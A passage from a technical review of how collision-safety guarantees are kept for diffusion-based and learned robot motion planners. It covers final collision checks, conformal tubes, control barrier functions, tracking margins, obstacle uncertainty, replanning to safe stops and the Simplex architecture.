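The paths from *Flow Motion Policy* may also need smoothing before a real robot can follow them. If they do, the collision check has to come after the smoothing.

### What the optimiser guarantees

The four systems check different things at different times.

| System | While it builds the trajectory | At the end | If no trajectory passes |
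|---|---|---|---|
| MPD | Penalties at 128 points | Keeps the valid trajectories | Counts as a failure |
| PRESTO | Penalties, for a fixed number of iterations | Counts colliding waypoints | Returns the least bad trajectory |
| Holzmann and colleagues | Hard constraints at 20 points | Solves again after 50 ms | Plans further ahead if time allows |
| *Flow Motion Policy* | No collision check | Tests the waypoints of all paths | Returns no path |

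At best, an optimiser returns a local solution that satisfies the constraints at the chosen points, within a tolerance. The gaps between those points matter more than in a tree planner with a sampled check, which tests an edge without changing it, because the optimiser moves the points in response to the penalties. In the example with the wall, it moved them until the obstacle lay between two of them. MPD's smooth curves make this less likely. At constant speed, the 128 points along a 2 m gripper path are 16 mm apart, but the spacing grows wherever the arm speeds up.

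A solver that enforces the equation of motion at each time step also leaves small errors, which can add up along the trajectory. Simulating the solver's controls from the start shows where the motion model would take the robot, so this simulated trajectory is the one to check.

An optimiser isn't complete either. Once it has reached a local minimum, more iterations from the same seed don't help, and its failure doesn't prove that no path exists. New random seeds may help, but even unlimited seeds wouldn't guarantee success if the trajectory has a fixed number of control points. MPD uses 22 to 30, and a path through a long maze may have more turns than such a curve can follow.

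### Restoring the guarantees

A final check makes the system sound again if it covers the whole trajectory, including the motion between the points, and the system rejects any trajectory that fails. The check should use its own collision model, since the optimiser may have exploited errors in the simplified model used to compute the penalties. In PRESTO's Level 4 test, an exact check of this kind would have rejected 17 colliding trajectories and reported them as failures.

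A sampling-based planner could then try the 17 remaining problems. If Bi-RRT solved them as often as it solved Level 4 problems in general, it would solve about eight with one more second. They are probably harder than average, so the real number may be lower.

For the whole system to be complete, the sampling planner must be able to return its own path. *VaPr* (2023) describes how cuRobo first tries to interpolate between the start and the goal, either directly or through a preset retracted pose. If that is impossible, a sampling-based planner finds a path, which cuRobo passes to its optimiser as a seed. If the optimiser can't produce a feasible trajectory, cuRobo starts again with new random seeds. Restarting makes success more likely, but it doesn't make the system complete, because the optimiser can fail every time, even from a good seed.

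An engineer can avoid this by storing the sampling planner's checked path and returning it whenever the optimised trajectory fails the final check. If the robot is an arm that can follow any collision-free path by moving slowly enough, the system is then probabilistically complete, provided the sampling planner covers the whole configuration space and has no time limit. For a car, the stored path has to come from a kinodynamic planner.

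## Can the generator itself carry a guarantee?

A generator can have guarantees of its own, but they cover less than a collision check does, and their conditions can fail during planning. One method gives the probability that a region around a predicted path contains a near-optimal path, but paths in that region can still collide. Other methods constrain a diffusion model while it denoises, and provably keep the result out of obstacles if an allowed correction exists at every step. In tests, these constraints greatly reduced collisions but did not eliminate them, so the finished trajectory still needs a collision check.

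### A tube that probably contains the best path

*Conformalized Non-uniform Sampling Strategies for Accelerated Sampling-based Motion Planning* (Natraj, Sinopoli and Kantaros, 2025) uses conformal prediction to decide where a planner should sample. Its planner, CP-RRT*, starts from a quick guess at the path. The guess can come from a grid search or a neural network, and it may collide or ignore the robot's dynamics. The method uses solved problems to estimate how far such guesses usually are from the best path.

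1. Collect N planning problems from the same source as those the robot will face, and compute a near-optimal path for each.
2. Run the predictor on each problem. Its score is the largest distance from any point on the near-optimal path to the nearest predicted point.
3. Sort the scores from smallest to largest. Use the one in position ⌈(1 − α)(N + 1)⌉ as the radius, where the brackets mean rounding up.
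4. For a new problem, run the predictor and draw a ball of this radius around each predicted point. Together the balls form a tube.

With N = 99 and α = 0.1, the position is 0.9 × 100 = 90, so the radius is the 90th smallest score. A new problem also has a score, although computing it requires solving the problem. If all 100 problems come independently from the same source, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. The near-optimal path leaves the tube only if that rank is 91 or higher, so the tube contains the path with probability 90%. This holds no matter how bad the predictor is, but a bad predictor makes the tube wider.

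The 90% is an average over new problems and over calibration sets. With 99 calibration problems, the true figure varies around 90% from set to set, with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. A small calibration set also limits how small α can be. Natraj and colleagues calibrated on 50 problems, so for α = 0.02 the radius is the largest of the 50 scores. For α = 0.01, the radius would have to be the 51st smallest score, which doesn't exist.

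The calibration paths came from 20,000 iterations of RRT*, because computing the true optimum is intractable. The guarantee therefore strictly covers paths of that quality. It also covers only the robot's position in the plane, since the tested predictors ignore heading and speed. A diffusion model could serve as the predictor, but if the planner draws 100 paths and keeps one, the calibration has to do the same.

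### What the tube does for the search

CP-RRT* draws each sample from the free part of the tube with a fixed probability and uniformly otherwise. If the predicted path for the disc robot is 8 m long and the tube's radius is 0.8 m, the tube covers about 15 of the room's 100 m². With a probability of one half, the tube then receives almost four times as many samples as under uniform sampling.

The planner checks every edge as usual, so its paths are as safe as those of an ordinary RRT*. If the tube misses the best path, the search takes longer, but the planner can still find a path using the uniform samples.

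Natraj and colleagues tested CP-RRT* on 100 m by 100 m maps with obstacles covering 10% to 50% of the area. They used A*, a standard grid search, as the predictor, and compared CP-RRT* with uniform sampling, sampling biased towards the goal, and the learned sampler of Ichter and colleagues. Every method always found a path. For a Dubins car, CP-RRT* took 40% to 75% less time than uniform sampling and 8% to 46% less than the faster of the other two samplers.

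They also ran the planners in ten random mazes, using a tube radius calibrated on the maps with the fewest obstacles. They acknowledge that the 90% guarantee no longer applies in these mazes. The second robot in the table is a car whose five state variables also include speed and curvature.

| Sampler | Dubins car: time saved | Dubins car: success | 5-D car: time saved | 5-D car: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
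| Uniform | – | 98% | – | 45% |
| Biased towards the goal | 1.8% | 100% | −15.4% | 40% |
| Learned (variational autoencoder) | 4.2% | 100% | 2.6% | 48% |
| CP-RRT* | 24.1% | 100% | 14.8% | 65% |

CP-RRT* probably does better here because A* searches each new maze from scratch, while the autoencoder was trained on maps with few obstacles. The advantage therefore comes more from the predictor than from the statistics. The 5-D car still failed in 35% of runs, which shows that even with a good tube in two dimensions, the search in the other three can be hard.

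A stronger guarantee doesn't necessarily make the planner faster. In maps with 30% obstacles, the 5-D car planned fastest with α = 0.4, when the tube is guaranteed to contain the best path only 60% of the time. With α = 0.02, the tube was wider, so sampling in it was closer to uniform, and the gains were usually the smallest. Natraj and colleagues also replaced A* with Gemini Pro, a vision-language model that takes an image of the map as input. The gains were similar, but the reported times leave out the 6.7 s the model took to produce each path, compared with 0.29 s for A*.

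### Penalties and guidance

The other approach is to make the generator itself avoid obstacles. The simplest way is to penalise collisions during training and then let the network generate trajectories without constraints. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) did this in *GeoSDF-Diff* for a point robot on flat maps. A penalty averaged over a trajectory's 64 points can be small even when the trajectory briefly collides. If one point is 0.1 units too close to an obstacle, the average squared error is the same as if every point were 0.0125 units too close. The researchers therefore added a term that approximates the penalty at the worst point, which raised the success rate from 60.7% to 65.2%.

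The test maps had about twice as many obstacles as the training maps. On the same problems, MPD, the guided diffusion planner by Carvalho and colleagues, succeeded 39.8% of the time, while RRT-Connect followed by an optimiser succeeded 99.6%. Training penalties can therefore make the network's proposals much better, but they guarantee nothing about a particular sample.

MPD uses cost guidance, which replaces the network's predicted mean μ at a denoising step with μ − η∇J(μ). Here J is a cost that rises near obstacles, and η sets how strongly the step pushes the trajectory away from them. The network's next prediction can move a waypoint back into an obstacle, and a larger η can produce a trajectory unlike any the network learned.

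In *PC-Diffuser*, Ku and Lyu (2026) tested guidance on 68 simulated driving scenarios in which a diffusion planner had collided every time. With guidance, the planner still collided in 74% of them.

### Projection

Projection moves each forbidden waypoint to the nearest allowed point. If a waypoint x is inside a round obstacle with centre c and radius r, its new position is c + r(x − c)/‖x − c‖. If the projection is exact and nothing changes the trajectory afterwards, every waypoint is allowed.

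Projection can push two neighbouring waypoints to opposite sides of an obstacle, so that the path between them goes through it, as in the earlier example of the optimiser and the wall.

Several constraints are harder to satisfy together. Suppose a point (x, y) must satisfy x ≥ 1 and y ≥ x + 1, and starts at (0, 0). The nearest point that satisfies the first constraint is (1, 0). From there, the nearest point that satisfies the second is (0, 1), which breaks the first again. Repeating the two projections moves the point towards (1, 2), which satisfies both, but stopping after one round would leave a violation. Repetition converges for straight-line constraints like these whenever an allowed point exists. It may not converge for obstacles, because the free space around them isn't convex.

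### Barrier functions and the two kinds of time

A control barrier function prevents a violation by limiting how fast the safety margin can shrink. Let b be the robot's distance from the obstacle minus a required margin, so that b is negative when the robot is too close. The condition is

db/dt ≥ −α(b),

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. If α(b) is simply b per second, a robot with 3 m to spare may approach at up to 3 m/s, and one with 0.5 m to spare at up to 0.5 m/s. It can keep getting closer but never uses up the margin. If b is already negative, the condition requires it to rise.

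Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeDiffuser*, apply this idea to the denoising process. In the first version, *SafeDiffuser* (2023), the condition for a waypoint x is

(db/dx)·u + α(b(x)) ≥ 0,

where u is the rate at which denoising moves the waypoint. At every denoising step, a small optimisation adjusts the network's update so that all the waypoints satisfy it. If this is possible at every step, and the steps are small enough, every waypoint reaches the allowed region during denoising and stays there.

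The choice of α matters because denoising starts from noise, which usually puts some waypoints inside obstacles. If a waypoint starts 0.2 m inside and α(b) = b, its depth after denoising time t can be as much as 0.2e^(−t) m, which never reaches zero. If instead α(b) = −√|b| for negative b, the waypoint gets out by t = 2√0.2, or about 0.9. The proof needs a function like the second one, which is infinitely steep at zero.

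A waypoint can also get stuck at the near side of an obstacle if the network pushes it toward the far side and the constraint stops it. *SafeDiffuser* has two variants that reduce this problem, one that relaxes the constraints and one that changes them over the course of denoising.

*CoBL-Diffusion* (2024) points out that the theorem concerns denoising time. A robot needs its margin to hold in real time. Even if every waypoint in the finished plan is allowed, two may be too far apart for the robot to travel between them in time. In one of Ku and Lyu's examples, *SafeDiffuser* produced a left turn that avoided the other cars but that no car could drive. In their 68 collision scenarios, its three variants collided 79% to 89% of the time. These results are consistent with the theorem, which doesn't cover the motion the car actually makes.

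### A car that can always stop

PC-Diffuser, Ku and Lyu's own planner, applies the barrier condition to a simulated drive. It repeats four operations at every denoising step.

1. Predict the finished trajectory from the current noisy one.
2. Simulate a car following that trajectory, with a tracking controller choosing the steering and speed.
3. At each simulated moment, keep the steering and change the speed as little as possible to satisfy the barrier condition for every vehicle that might come too close.
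4. Add noise to the corrected trajectory and continue denoising.

Their theorem is that a car that is currently safe always has an allowed speed. If driving forward would increase its distance from the other vehicle, any speed is allowed. Otherwise the car can choose zero, which keeps the distance constant. A car that always chooses an allowed speed therefore stays safe.

This proof relies on two assumptions that often fail in traffic. First, the car must be able to reach the allowed speed at once. Suppose it drives at 10 m/s with 5 m to spare, and α(b) = b per second, so the allowed speed is 5 m/s. Slowing to that speed within one simulation step of 0.1 s requires braking at 50 m/s², about five times what a car can manage. Second, the equation for the changing distance includes only the motion of the planner's own car. If another vehicle approaches at 5 m/s, the gap keeps shrinking at 5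 m/s even after the planner's car stops.

The implementation includes slack variables, which let the solver violate the barrier condition for a penalty. Ku and Lyu report that it does so in some steps, though less often as denoising progresses.

PC-Diffuser reduced the collision rate on the 68 scenarios from 100% to 10.29% (seven scenarios). The other methods' percentages fit a set of 70 scenarios better than 68, so the comparison may not be exact, but this can't explain such a large gap. Ku and Lyu attribute the remaining collisions to simulated traffic that sometimes closes in on the car from all directions, a case the theorem doesn't cover. On a broader set of ordinary scenarios, the overall driving score rose from 0.83 to 0.88, so the car did not avoid collisions merely by staying still.

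### Several robots

With several robots, each must avoid the obstacles and every other robot. *MA-SafeDiffuser* (Ravish, Kushwaha and colleagues, 2026) extends *SafeDiffuser* by adding a barrier function for each pair of robots. One central computer can correct all the trajectories together, or each robot can correct its own using positions that its neighbours report.

The main theorem requires smooth barrier functions, small denoising steps, limited updates and a correction that satisfies all the constraints at every step. By default, the planner constrains only the first waypoint of each trajectory. The proof covers the other waypoints only if the planner constrains all of them for a period or uses a smoothing term that spreads the margin along the trajectory.

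According to the main text, an allowed waypoint stays allowed after each step, but the proof in the appendix shows only that the barrier value b stays above −c·Δτ². Here Δτ is the step length, and c depends on how sharply the barrier curves and how fast waypoints move. Suppose an obstacle has a radius of 0.25 m and b is the squared distance from its centre minus 0.25². If a waypoint moves up to 6 cm per step, it can end up 7 mm inside the obstacle after one step, and later steps can add to the error, but a small extra margin fixes this.

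A separate theorem covers the version without a central computer. If the reported positions are wrong by at most ε, each robot must keep a margin proportional to ε. The theorem also requires α to have a limited slope, but waypoints that start inside an obstacle need an α that is infinitely steep at zero. The theorem therefore covers such waypoints only if the planner starts with a looser boundary and tightens it gradually.

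Ravish and colleagues tested teams of two, four and eight robots in a maze of 36 rooms joined by narrow doors. They counted passing too close to a wall, crossing a wall and leaving the maze as violations. The constraints reduced violations by 54% to 73% with a central computer and by 20% to 39% without one, and the robots still reached their goals. With eight robots and a central computer, the average fell from 87 violations per run to 40. These counts include many harmless near misses but leave out robots that come too close to each other, which the pairwise constraints are supposed to prevent.

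*Model-Based Diffusion Optimal Control for Multi-Robot Motion Planning* (He, Shaoul and Li, 2026) builds a diffusion planner without a neural network. At each denoising step, the planner draws many control sequences and simulates them with a known motion model. Before applying each control, it moves the control to a nearby one that satisfies a linear approximation of the barrier condition. It then averages the simulated trajectories, giving more weight to those with lower cost.

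They prove that every simulated state is safe at the discrete time steps under these premises.

- The robot starts in a safe state.
- At least one allowed control exists at every step, and the planner applies one.
- The error of the linear approximation is small enough for an extra margin to absorb it.

He and colleagues state that the guarantee may fail if no allowed control exists or if the linear approximation is too inaccurate. In the first case, the planner enlarges its safety buffer and runs again until it finds an allowed control. A larger buffer may make the robot turn away earlier, but it also leaves less free space. He and colleagues don't prove that this process ends.

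The planner also corrects for one constraint at a time, so with several obstacles a single pass may leave one constraint unsatisfied. The proof assumes that the final control satisfies every constraint. The algorithm as printed returns a weighted average of safe trajectories, and this average can collide with an obstacle if the trajectories pass it on different sides.

The multi-robot version catches such errors with a separate test. It plans for each robot alone, discards infeasible trajectories, and checks the rest for collisions between robots. For each collision, it creates two alternatives, one in which the first robot must avoid that spot at that moment and one in which the second must. It then replans and checks again until a set of trajectories has no collisions at the time steps it tests. The guarantee that the robots avoid each other therefore comes from the collision test.

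### What built-in constraints save

A planner that relies only on rejection can waste nearly all of its samples in a tight space, because almost every random trajectory collides. He and colleagues call these "dead samples" because they give the planner no information about which way to improve. In their tests on two maps with a narrow gap, every candidate generated with the barrier correction passed through the gap without a collision. With two standard optimisers that penalise collisions instead, fewer than 1% did on the harder map.

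For RRT*, the figures were 66% and 42%, but these are percentages of tree vertices rather than complete trajectories, so they aren't directly comparable. The 100% was also measured after the planner had corrected every control.

He and colleagues compared their planner with a learned diffusion planner that had picked up jerky motion from the RRT* paths it was trained on. Their planner produced shorter, smoother paths in a tenth to a fifth of the time. It coordinated up to 20 robots on small maps, while the learned planner failed beyond 10 to 12. On maps with random obstacles, however, their planner sometimes returned no valid trajectory, usually because a robot had hit an obstacle.

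Correcting a trajectory during denoising lets the generator adapt to the correction. When Ku and Lyu applied their speed correction only once, at the end, instead of at every step, the collision rate rose from 10.3% to 16.9%. However, correcting at every step made planning five times slower than with no correction, while the single correction made it 1.5 times slower. With correction at every step, the planner produced about two plans per second, so a car at 10 m/s would travel 5 m while it computed one.

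*D-SafeMPC* (Sayar, Daş and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason to intervene early. If a diffusion model gives a model predictive controller a poor trajectory, the controller may never converge to a safe one. In *D-SafeMPC*, barrier functions guide the denoising, and the controller refines the trajectory at every step. On a simulated Franka arm, this improved safety, success rates and planning efficiency over earlier methods. The planner also ran on a real arm.

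### Compared with an external check

The table compares these guarantees with a collision check on the finished path, which works for any generator.

| Method | What it assumes | What the proof covers | If no safe sample exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natraj and colleagues | New problems come from the same source as the calibration problems | The tube contains a near-optimal path with probability 1 − α | The planner keeps searching and returns no path |
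| Xiao and colleagues | Every denoising step has an allowed correction | The finished waypoints are allowed | Waypoints get stuck, or the relaxed variant permits violations |
| Ku and Lyu | The car can stop at once and other vehicles stand still | The simulated car keeps its distance | The solver breaks the condition at a cost |
| Ravish and colleagues | Allowed corrections exist, and the margin spreads from the first waypoint | All waypoints are allowed, up to a small error | The relaxed variant permits violations |
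| He and colleagues | Allowed controls exist, and the linear approximation is accurate | Simulated states are safe at each time step | The planner runs again with a larger buffer |
| External check | The checker is exact and the map is correct | The whole returned path is free of collisions | The planner reports failure |

The external check depends on assumptions such as a correct map, but not on how the generator works. The proof for a constrained generator also assumes a correct map, and it adds conditions on the solver, the step size and the motion model.

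The two approaches work well together because the constraints give the planner more usable candidates, and the check rejects those for which a premise failed. The generator can also detect some of these failures. If PC-Diffuser's solver uses a slack variable, or He and colleagues' planner finds no allowed control, the proof no longer covers that trajectory, so the planner can reject it before the collision check. A trajectory that raises no such warning may still be unsafe, because the solver can't detect an error in the map or a vehicle that changes course.

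Built-in constraints can also exclude safe motions. With α(b) = b per second, a car 3 m from a wall is not allowed to drive towards it at 5 m/s, although with good brakes it could stop within 1.6 m. If the only solution requires such a motion, the constrained generator never produces it, however many samples it draws. A planner that has to remain complete should therefore draw some of its samples without the barrier condition and use the collision check to reject the unsafe ones.

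## Does a checked plan stay safe when the robot carries it out?

A checked plan stays safe only if it leaves enough room for errors. The collision check covers the motion the model predicts, but a real robot always deviates somewhat from that motion. Obstacles may also move, or may not be where the map shows them. The planner can allow for these errors by enlarging the obstacles, provided each error has a known limit. A moving robot also needs a stopping manoeuvre that has already passed the check, in case the planner finds no new path in time.

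### Eight collisions from checked plans

Hassidof and colleagues had a real car follow ten plans from DiTree and ten from a plain RRT around a sharp corner. Both planners used the same motion model and collision check. The car hit an obstacle in eight of the ten RRT runs and in none of the DiTree runs.

A motion capture system measured the car's position, and a simple controller steered it towards a point further along the path. The car strayed by an average of 0.5 m from the RRT paths and 0.28 m from the DiTree paths. Hassidof and colleagues attribute the collisions to the controller overshooting in tight manoeuvres and to tracking errors close to obstacles. The uncalibrated car model also made the paths harder to follow. Hassidof and colleagues don't mention checking the paths again after smoothing them, so some of the collisions may already have been in the smoothed paths.

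Both planners used the same check, so the difference must come from the sampler. RRT accepts any edge that passes, even one that clears an obstacle by only a centimetre. Hassidof and colleagues trained DiTree's network on expert data after removing states close to obstacles, so its paths tend to stay away from them. Its paths were also easier to follow, as the smaller deviation shows. The test doesn't separate the effect of extra clearance from the effect of easier tracking.

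The network only tends to keep the margin it learned from data, and it might pass closer to a wall on another map. Ten runs are also too few to rule out occasional collisions. The test did not include an RRT with enlarged obstacles, which would have had a margin of known size.

### How far an uncorrected robot drifts

If a robot plays back its planned controls without correcting itself, small errors can grow. Kleinbort and colleagues limit this growth in a lemma of their completeness proof. Suppose the robot starts at most δ from the planned state, and its control is constant but differs from the planned one by Δu. After a time T, its distance from the planned state is at most

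e^(KₓT)·δ + K_u·T·e^(KₓT)·Δu,

where Kₓ and K_u are the Lipschitz constants for the state and the control.

For the car that drives at 5 m/s with a turning radius of 5 m, we can combine position and heading in one distance by multiplying heading errors by 5 m. Then Kₓ is 1 per second and K_u is 5 m. Suppose the car starts with a heading error of 0.01 rad (about half a degree), so δ is 5 cm, and its turn rate is off by 0.05 rad/s, which is 5% of the maximum. The table compares the bound with the car's sideways error on a straight road.

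| Time | Sideways error | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 17 cm | 0.8 m |
| 2 s | 60 cm | 4.1 m |
| 3 s | 1.3 m | 16 m |

After 2 s, the error exceeds the 56 cm by which this car cleared the building in the earlier example. The bound is much too large to serve as a margin, because it allows for the worst system with these constants. It also holds only if the plan and the robot obey the same equation of motion, so it covers a steering offset but not tyres that slip when the model predicts grip.

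### Margins from a feedback controller

A feedback controller measures how far the robot is from its plan and corrects the error, so the error doesn't have to grow with time. Suppose wind pushes a robot sideways at up to 0.1 m/s, and the controller moves it back at 2 m/s per metre of deviation. At 5 cm, the correction is 0.1 m/s, enough to cancel the strongest wind. A robot that starts within 5 cm of its plan therefore stays within 5 cm, however long the plan is. If the plan passes a collision check with every obstacle thickened by 5 cm, the robot can't hit the real obstacles.

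Li, Kurtz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Hierarchical Planning and Tracking*, look for such a limit on robots with more complicated dynamics. The planner uses a simple model, and a neural controller makes the full model follow the plan. They train the controller together with a function V of the tracking error that is zero when there is no error. V must fall whenever it is 1 or more, for every command within the planner's limits and every permitted disturbance. If V starts below 1, it stays below 1, because to get higher it would have to rise through 1, where it must fall.

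Training on examples can't prove that this condition holds everywhere, so after each round of training a solver searches for a combination of error, command and disturbance that violates it. Any violations go into the training data for the next round, and the process ends when the solver finds none. The proof is valid only to the solver's numerical precision and only for the range of errors the solver searched, which must include every error with V up to 1.

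Li and colleagues tested the method only in simulation. In one example, a quadrotor with ten state variables flew in wind of up to 0.1 m/s. Its planner treated it as a point that could move at up to 0.5 m/s along each axis. The planned path avoided the enlarged obstacles, and the quadrotor stayed within its error bound.

A learned sampler could propose the plans for such a controller, because the proof covers every plan that obeys the simple model and its limits. Smoothing the path afterwards, as in DiTree's car test, could make it violate the model or its limits.

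In *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners*, Nath, Yin and Chou (2025) verify plans from generative models one at a time. A diffusion model has far too many neurons for current verification software, so they fix one of its plans and verify a controller with two hidden layers of eight neurons each that follows it. For each time step, the software computes a box containing every state the robot could reach from any start in a given set under any permitted disturbance. If no box touches an obstacle and the last one lies in the goal region, they add the plan to a library.

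A diffusion model generated 126 plans for a simulated quadcopter moving in a vertical plane. Of these, 78.5% were safe to execute without feedback and 94.4% were safe with the controller, so feedback alone did not make every plan safe. In another test, a million random simulations of one plan produced only seven collisions, so a modest number of trials would probably miss them. The boxes overlapped the obstacle, so the method would have rejected that plan at once.

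Verification took between 52 s and 36 minutes per plan, so it has to happen in advance. At run time, the diffusion model generates a new plan, and the robot follows the most similar verified plan in the library. The proof covers the robot's state only at separate time steps, usually 0.05 s apart, so motion between them needs a small extra margin.

Margins also reduce the space the robot can move through. The disc robot's corridor leaves 0.2 m on each side, so a 0.2 m margin for tracking error closes it. In simulated navigation among moving obstacles, *SCET-CBF* (2026) added a bound on the execution error to each obstacle's radius. Over 400 runs, contacts fell from 50 to zero, but completed runs fell from 179 to 167.

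### Obstacles in uncertain positions

Sensors give only an estimate of where an obstacle is. Axelrod, Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez (2017), in *Provably Safe Robot Navigation with Obstacle Uncertainty*, represent this uncertainty with shadows. An ε-shadow is a region that contains the whole obstacle with probability at least 1 − ε. If the robot's path stays out of an obstacle's shadow, the robot hits that obstacle with probability at most ε. If the path avoids the shadows of several obstacles, the probability of hitting any of them is at most the sum of their ε values.

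The limit on collision probability has to apply to the whole path rather than to each point. Suppose a box stands in one of ten places across a street, each equally likely. Each place has a 90% chance of being free, but a path that passes through all ten will certainly hit the box.

Axelrod and colleagues find the risk of a given path by enlarging each obstacle's shadow until it almost touches the path, then adding up the resulting ε values. Suppose a path passes two walls, and the estimated position of each has a Gaussian error with a standard deviation of 5 cm. If the path clears the first wall by 15 cm and the second by 20 cm, their risks are 0.135% and 0.003%, so the total is at most about 0.14%. Giving both walls the same ε would double the total, because the distant wall would count as much as the near one.

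The method needs few collision checks even for very small risks. In one example, it certified a risk of 0.0022% with six checks per obstacle. Simulation would need hundreds of thousands of runs to observe a few collisions at that rate. The result depends on the assumed error distribution, which here is Gaussian for each obstacle face.

Axelrod and colleagues also built the risk limit into an RRT. Before adding an edge, the planner calculates the risk of the whole path from the root to the new vertex, and discards the edge if that risk exceeds the limit. With a limit of 0.5%, the planner found a path out of a box through the wider of two exits, with a certified risk below 0.26%.

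They do not believe that this planner is probabilistically complete. The ball-covering proof for RRT relies on extending whichever vertex is nearest to the sample, but here that vertex may already have used up so much of its permitted risk that the planner can't extend it, even if a safer route to the same place exists. Mixing in uniform samples doesn't solve this, because the problem is which path the tree keeps to each place.

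Replanning can also push a robot's total collision risk above a limit that each plan meets. In an example by Axelrod and colleagues, a robot always follows a plan with a collision risk of at most 0.3. Most of the first plan's risk comes from the first obstacle. After passing it, the robot switches to a shorter path whose remaining risk is again just under 0.3. Over the whole run, the robot collides with probability 0.51, which is 1 − 0.7². To prevent this, the planner has to add the risk the robot has already taken to the risk of the remaining path.

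### Moving obstacles and unseen space

If an obstacle's maximum speed is known, the planner can enlarge the obstacle by the distance it could cover. *SANDO* (Kondo, Tordesillas and colleagues, 2026) does this for a drone, with a separate enlargement for each part of the trajectory. If people walk at up to 1.5 m/s and each part lasts 0.5 s, the planner enlarges a person by 0.75 m for the first part and 3 m for the fourth. Using 3 m throughout would also be safe, but it could block the drone's way from the start.

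Space that the sensors can't see may hide other moving obstacles. The planner can enlarge the unseen region in the same way, assuming that one could emerge from any point on its edge at any moment.

The trajectory is made up of smooth curves, each defined by four control points, and each curve stays inside the convex hull of its control points. The planner places all four points in a convex region free of enlarged obstacles, so the whole curve avoids them, not only at sampled points. Kondo and colleagues prove that, under these assumptions, the drone doesn't collide during the planned trajectory.

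- No obstacle moves faster than the assumed maximum.
- The errors in the obstacles' estimated positions are within a known limit.
- The estimated sizes are at least as large as the true ones.
- The drone follows its trajectory exactly.
- Every moving obstacle that the drone isn't tracking is in unseen space.

Kondo and colleagues acknowledge that real drones don't meet all of these conditions exactly. For example, a sensor often sees only one side of an obstacle and can underestimate the obstacle's size. On the real drone, they added a 0.3 m buffer for position and tracking errors combined. The drone made six safe flights among static obstacles and twelve among moving ones.

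Allowing for worst-case speeds can enlarge the obstacles too much, so other planners estimate from data how far obstacles usually stray from their predicted positions. *Safe-Ballbot* (2026), a planner for a robot that balances on a ball, sets its margins with conformal prediction. This reduced collisions but did not eliminate them, because the probability that a margin is large enough applies to only one obstacle at one future time step.

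A plan with 20 steps and three obstacles has 60 margins. If each fails with probability 5%, the failure probabilities add up to 300%, which gives no guarantee for the whole plan. Limiting the total to 5% requires each margin to hold with probability 99.92%, which takes at least 1,199 calibration examples and makes the margins wider. Even then, the guarantee covers only one plan, and a long run contains many plans.

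### When no plan arrives in time

A poor sampler can keep a sound planner from returning any path before the deadline, as happened in most of DiTree's car trials on the Corridor map. A parked car only has to wait, but a car driving at 10 m/s that allows half a second for planning travels 5 m in that time and then has no plan to follow.

Average planning time is a poor guide to whether a planner will meet a deadline. On one map, DiTree solved all 20 of its car trials in 5.1 s on average, but the standard deviation was 9.1 s, so some trials must have taken far longer. An engineer who sets a deadline needs to know how often the planner exceeds it, and on which problems.

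### Replanning from one stop to the next

A robot can tolerate missed replanning deadlines if every plan ends with a stop and passes the check all the way to that stop.

1. The robot starts at rest in a place where it can safely stay.
2. While it follows one plan, the planner searches for the next. The new plan must start where the robot will be at the time of the switch, and it must also end with a stop.
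3. If the new plan passes the check before that time, the robot switches to it. Otherwise, it keeps following the old plan until it stops.

The robot is always following a plan that has been checked up to a safe stop, so it can stay safe without the next one. If the network produces useless output, runs too slowly or crashes, the only effect is that the robot stops more often.

The need to stop limits the robot's speed. Suppose a car drives at 10 m/s, brakes at 5 m/s² and replans every 0.5 s. It travels 5 m while it computes a new plan and another 5 m before it can switch plans again, and then needs 10 m to stop. So when it starts computing, it must have confirmed that the next 20 m will be free. If its sensors can confirm only 10 m of free space, it can't safely drive faster than 6.2 m/s. Tracking errors and moving obstacles lower this limit further.

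*From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2025) applies the scheme to robot arms that work next to people. A diffusion model proposes a short sequence of actions, and a system called PACS turns it into a trajectory within the arm's speed and acceleration limits. Up to 1,000 times a second, PACS checks the next piece of the trajectory together with a stop that follows the same path. The check covers everywhere a person could move in that time, with allowances for sensor delay and for measurement and tracking errors. If the check fails, the arm carries out the last stop that passed.

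PACS brakes the arm along its planned path because swerving would take it into states that the network never saw in training. Römer and colleagues compared PACS with a control barrier function, which steers the arm away from obstacles, on three simulated tasks with a ball moving across the table. With PACS, the arm succeeded 69% of the time when it had to be at rest before any possible contact, and 72% when gentle contact was allowed. With the control barrier function, it succeeded only 4% of the time.

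A standard controller without safety checks completed 91%. A version marked "off" in the results, presumably PACS with its safety check disabled, completed 70%. If so, the lost tasks are due to how PACS turns actions into trajectories, and the safety stops account for almost none of them.

The induction requires that the robot can safely remain where it stops. This is usually reasonable for an arm, and the stricter setting still allows a person to walk into a stationary arm. For a car, Ku and Lyu warn that emergency braking can itself be dangerous in dense traffic. If replanning fails in *SANDO*, the drone continues on its last trajectory and then hovers, but another object could fly into it. Kondo and colleagues therefore claim safety for one trajectory at a time and leave safety over repeated replanning open.

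The error limits must also hold every time. If each check allows a 0.1% risk of collision, the chance of at least one collision over 500 plans could reach 50% unless the planner tracks the accumulated risk, as Axelrod and colleagues propose.

### Inputs that slow or mislead the network

Someone could try to attack a learned sampler by arranging obstacles so that nearly all its proposals collide or lead to dead ends. A robot that always has a checked stop available would not crash, but it might stop repeatedly. The Corridor map had a similar effect by accident. Hassidof and colleagues tested DiTree on unfamiliar maps but did not search for the ones that slow it down most, so their results don't show how bad the worst case is. Running a plain RRT alongside DiTree would limit the slowdown.

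An input that corrupts the map is more dangerous, because the collision checker also relies on the map. If the sensors miss a glass door, the network may propose a path through it, and the checker will accept that path. The stopping manoeuvre passes the same check, so it may also hit the glass.

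## How do deployed systems and safety standards treat a learned proposer with a separate check?

Deployed systems and safety standards generally treat the learned proposer as untrusted. The evidence of safety has to come from the check and from the safe action that replaces a rejected proposal. Aviation has had a standard for this arrangement since 2017, and Waymo, Zoox and NVIDIA describe versions of it for automated driving. A sampler is usually not a safety component if a sound check screens its proposals. Perception is the weak point, because if it misses an obstacle, the planner may propose a path through the obstacle and the check may accept it.

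### The Simplex architecture

In 1998, Seto and colleagues proposed the Simplex architecture, which lets engineers run a controller they can't verify alongside one they can. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three parts: a high-performance controller that normally runs the machine, a simple safe controller that stands by, and a monitor that switches control between them. In automated driving, engineers often call the high-performance controller the doer and the monitor the checker.

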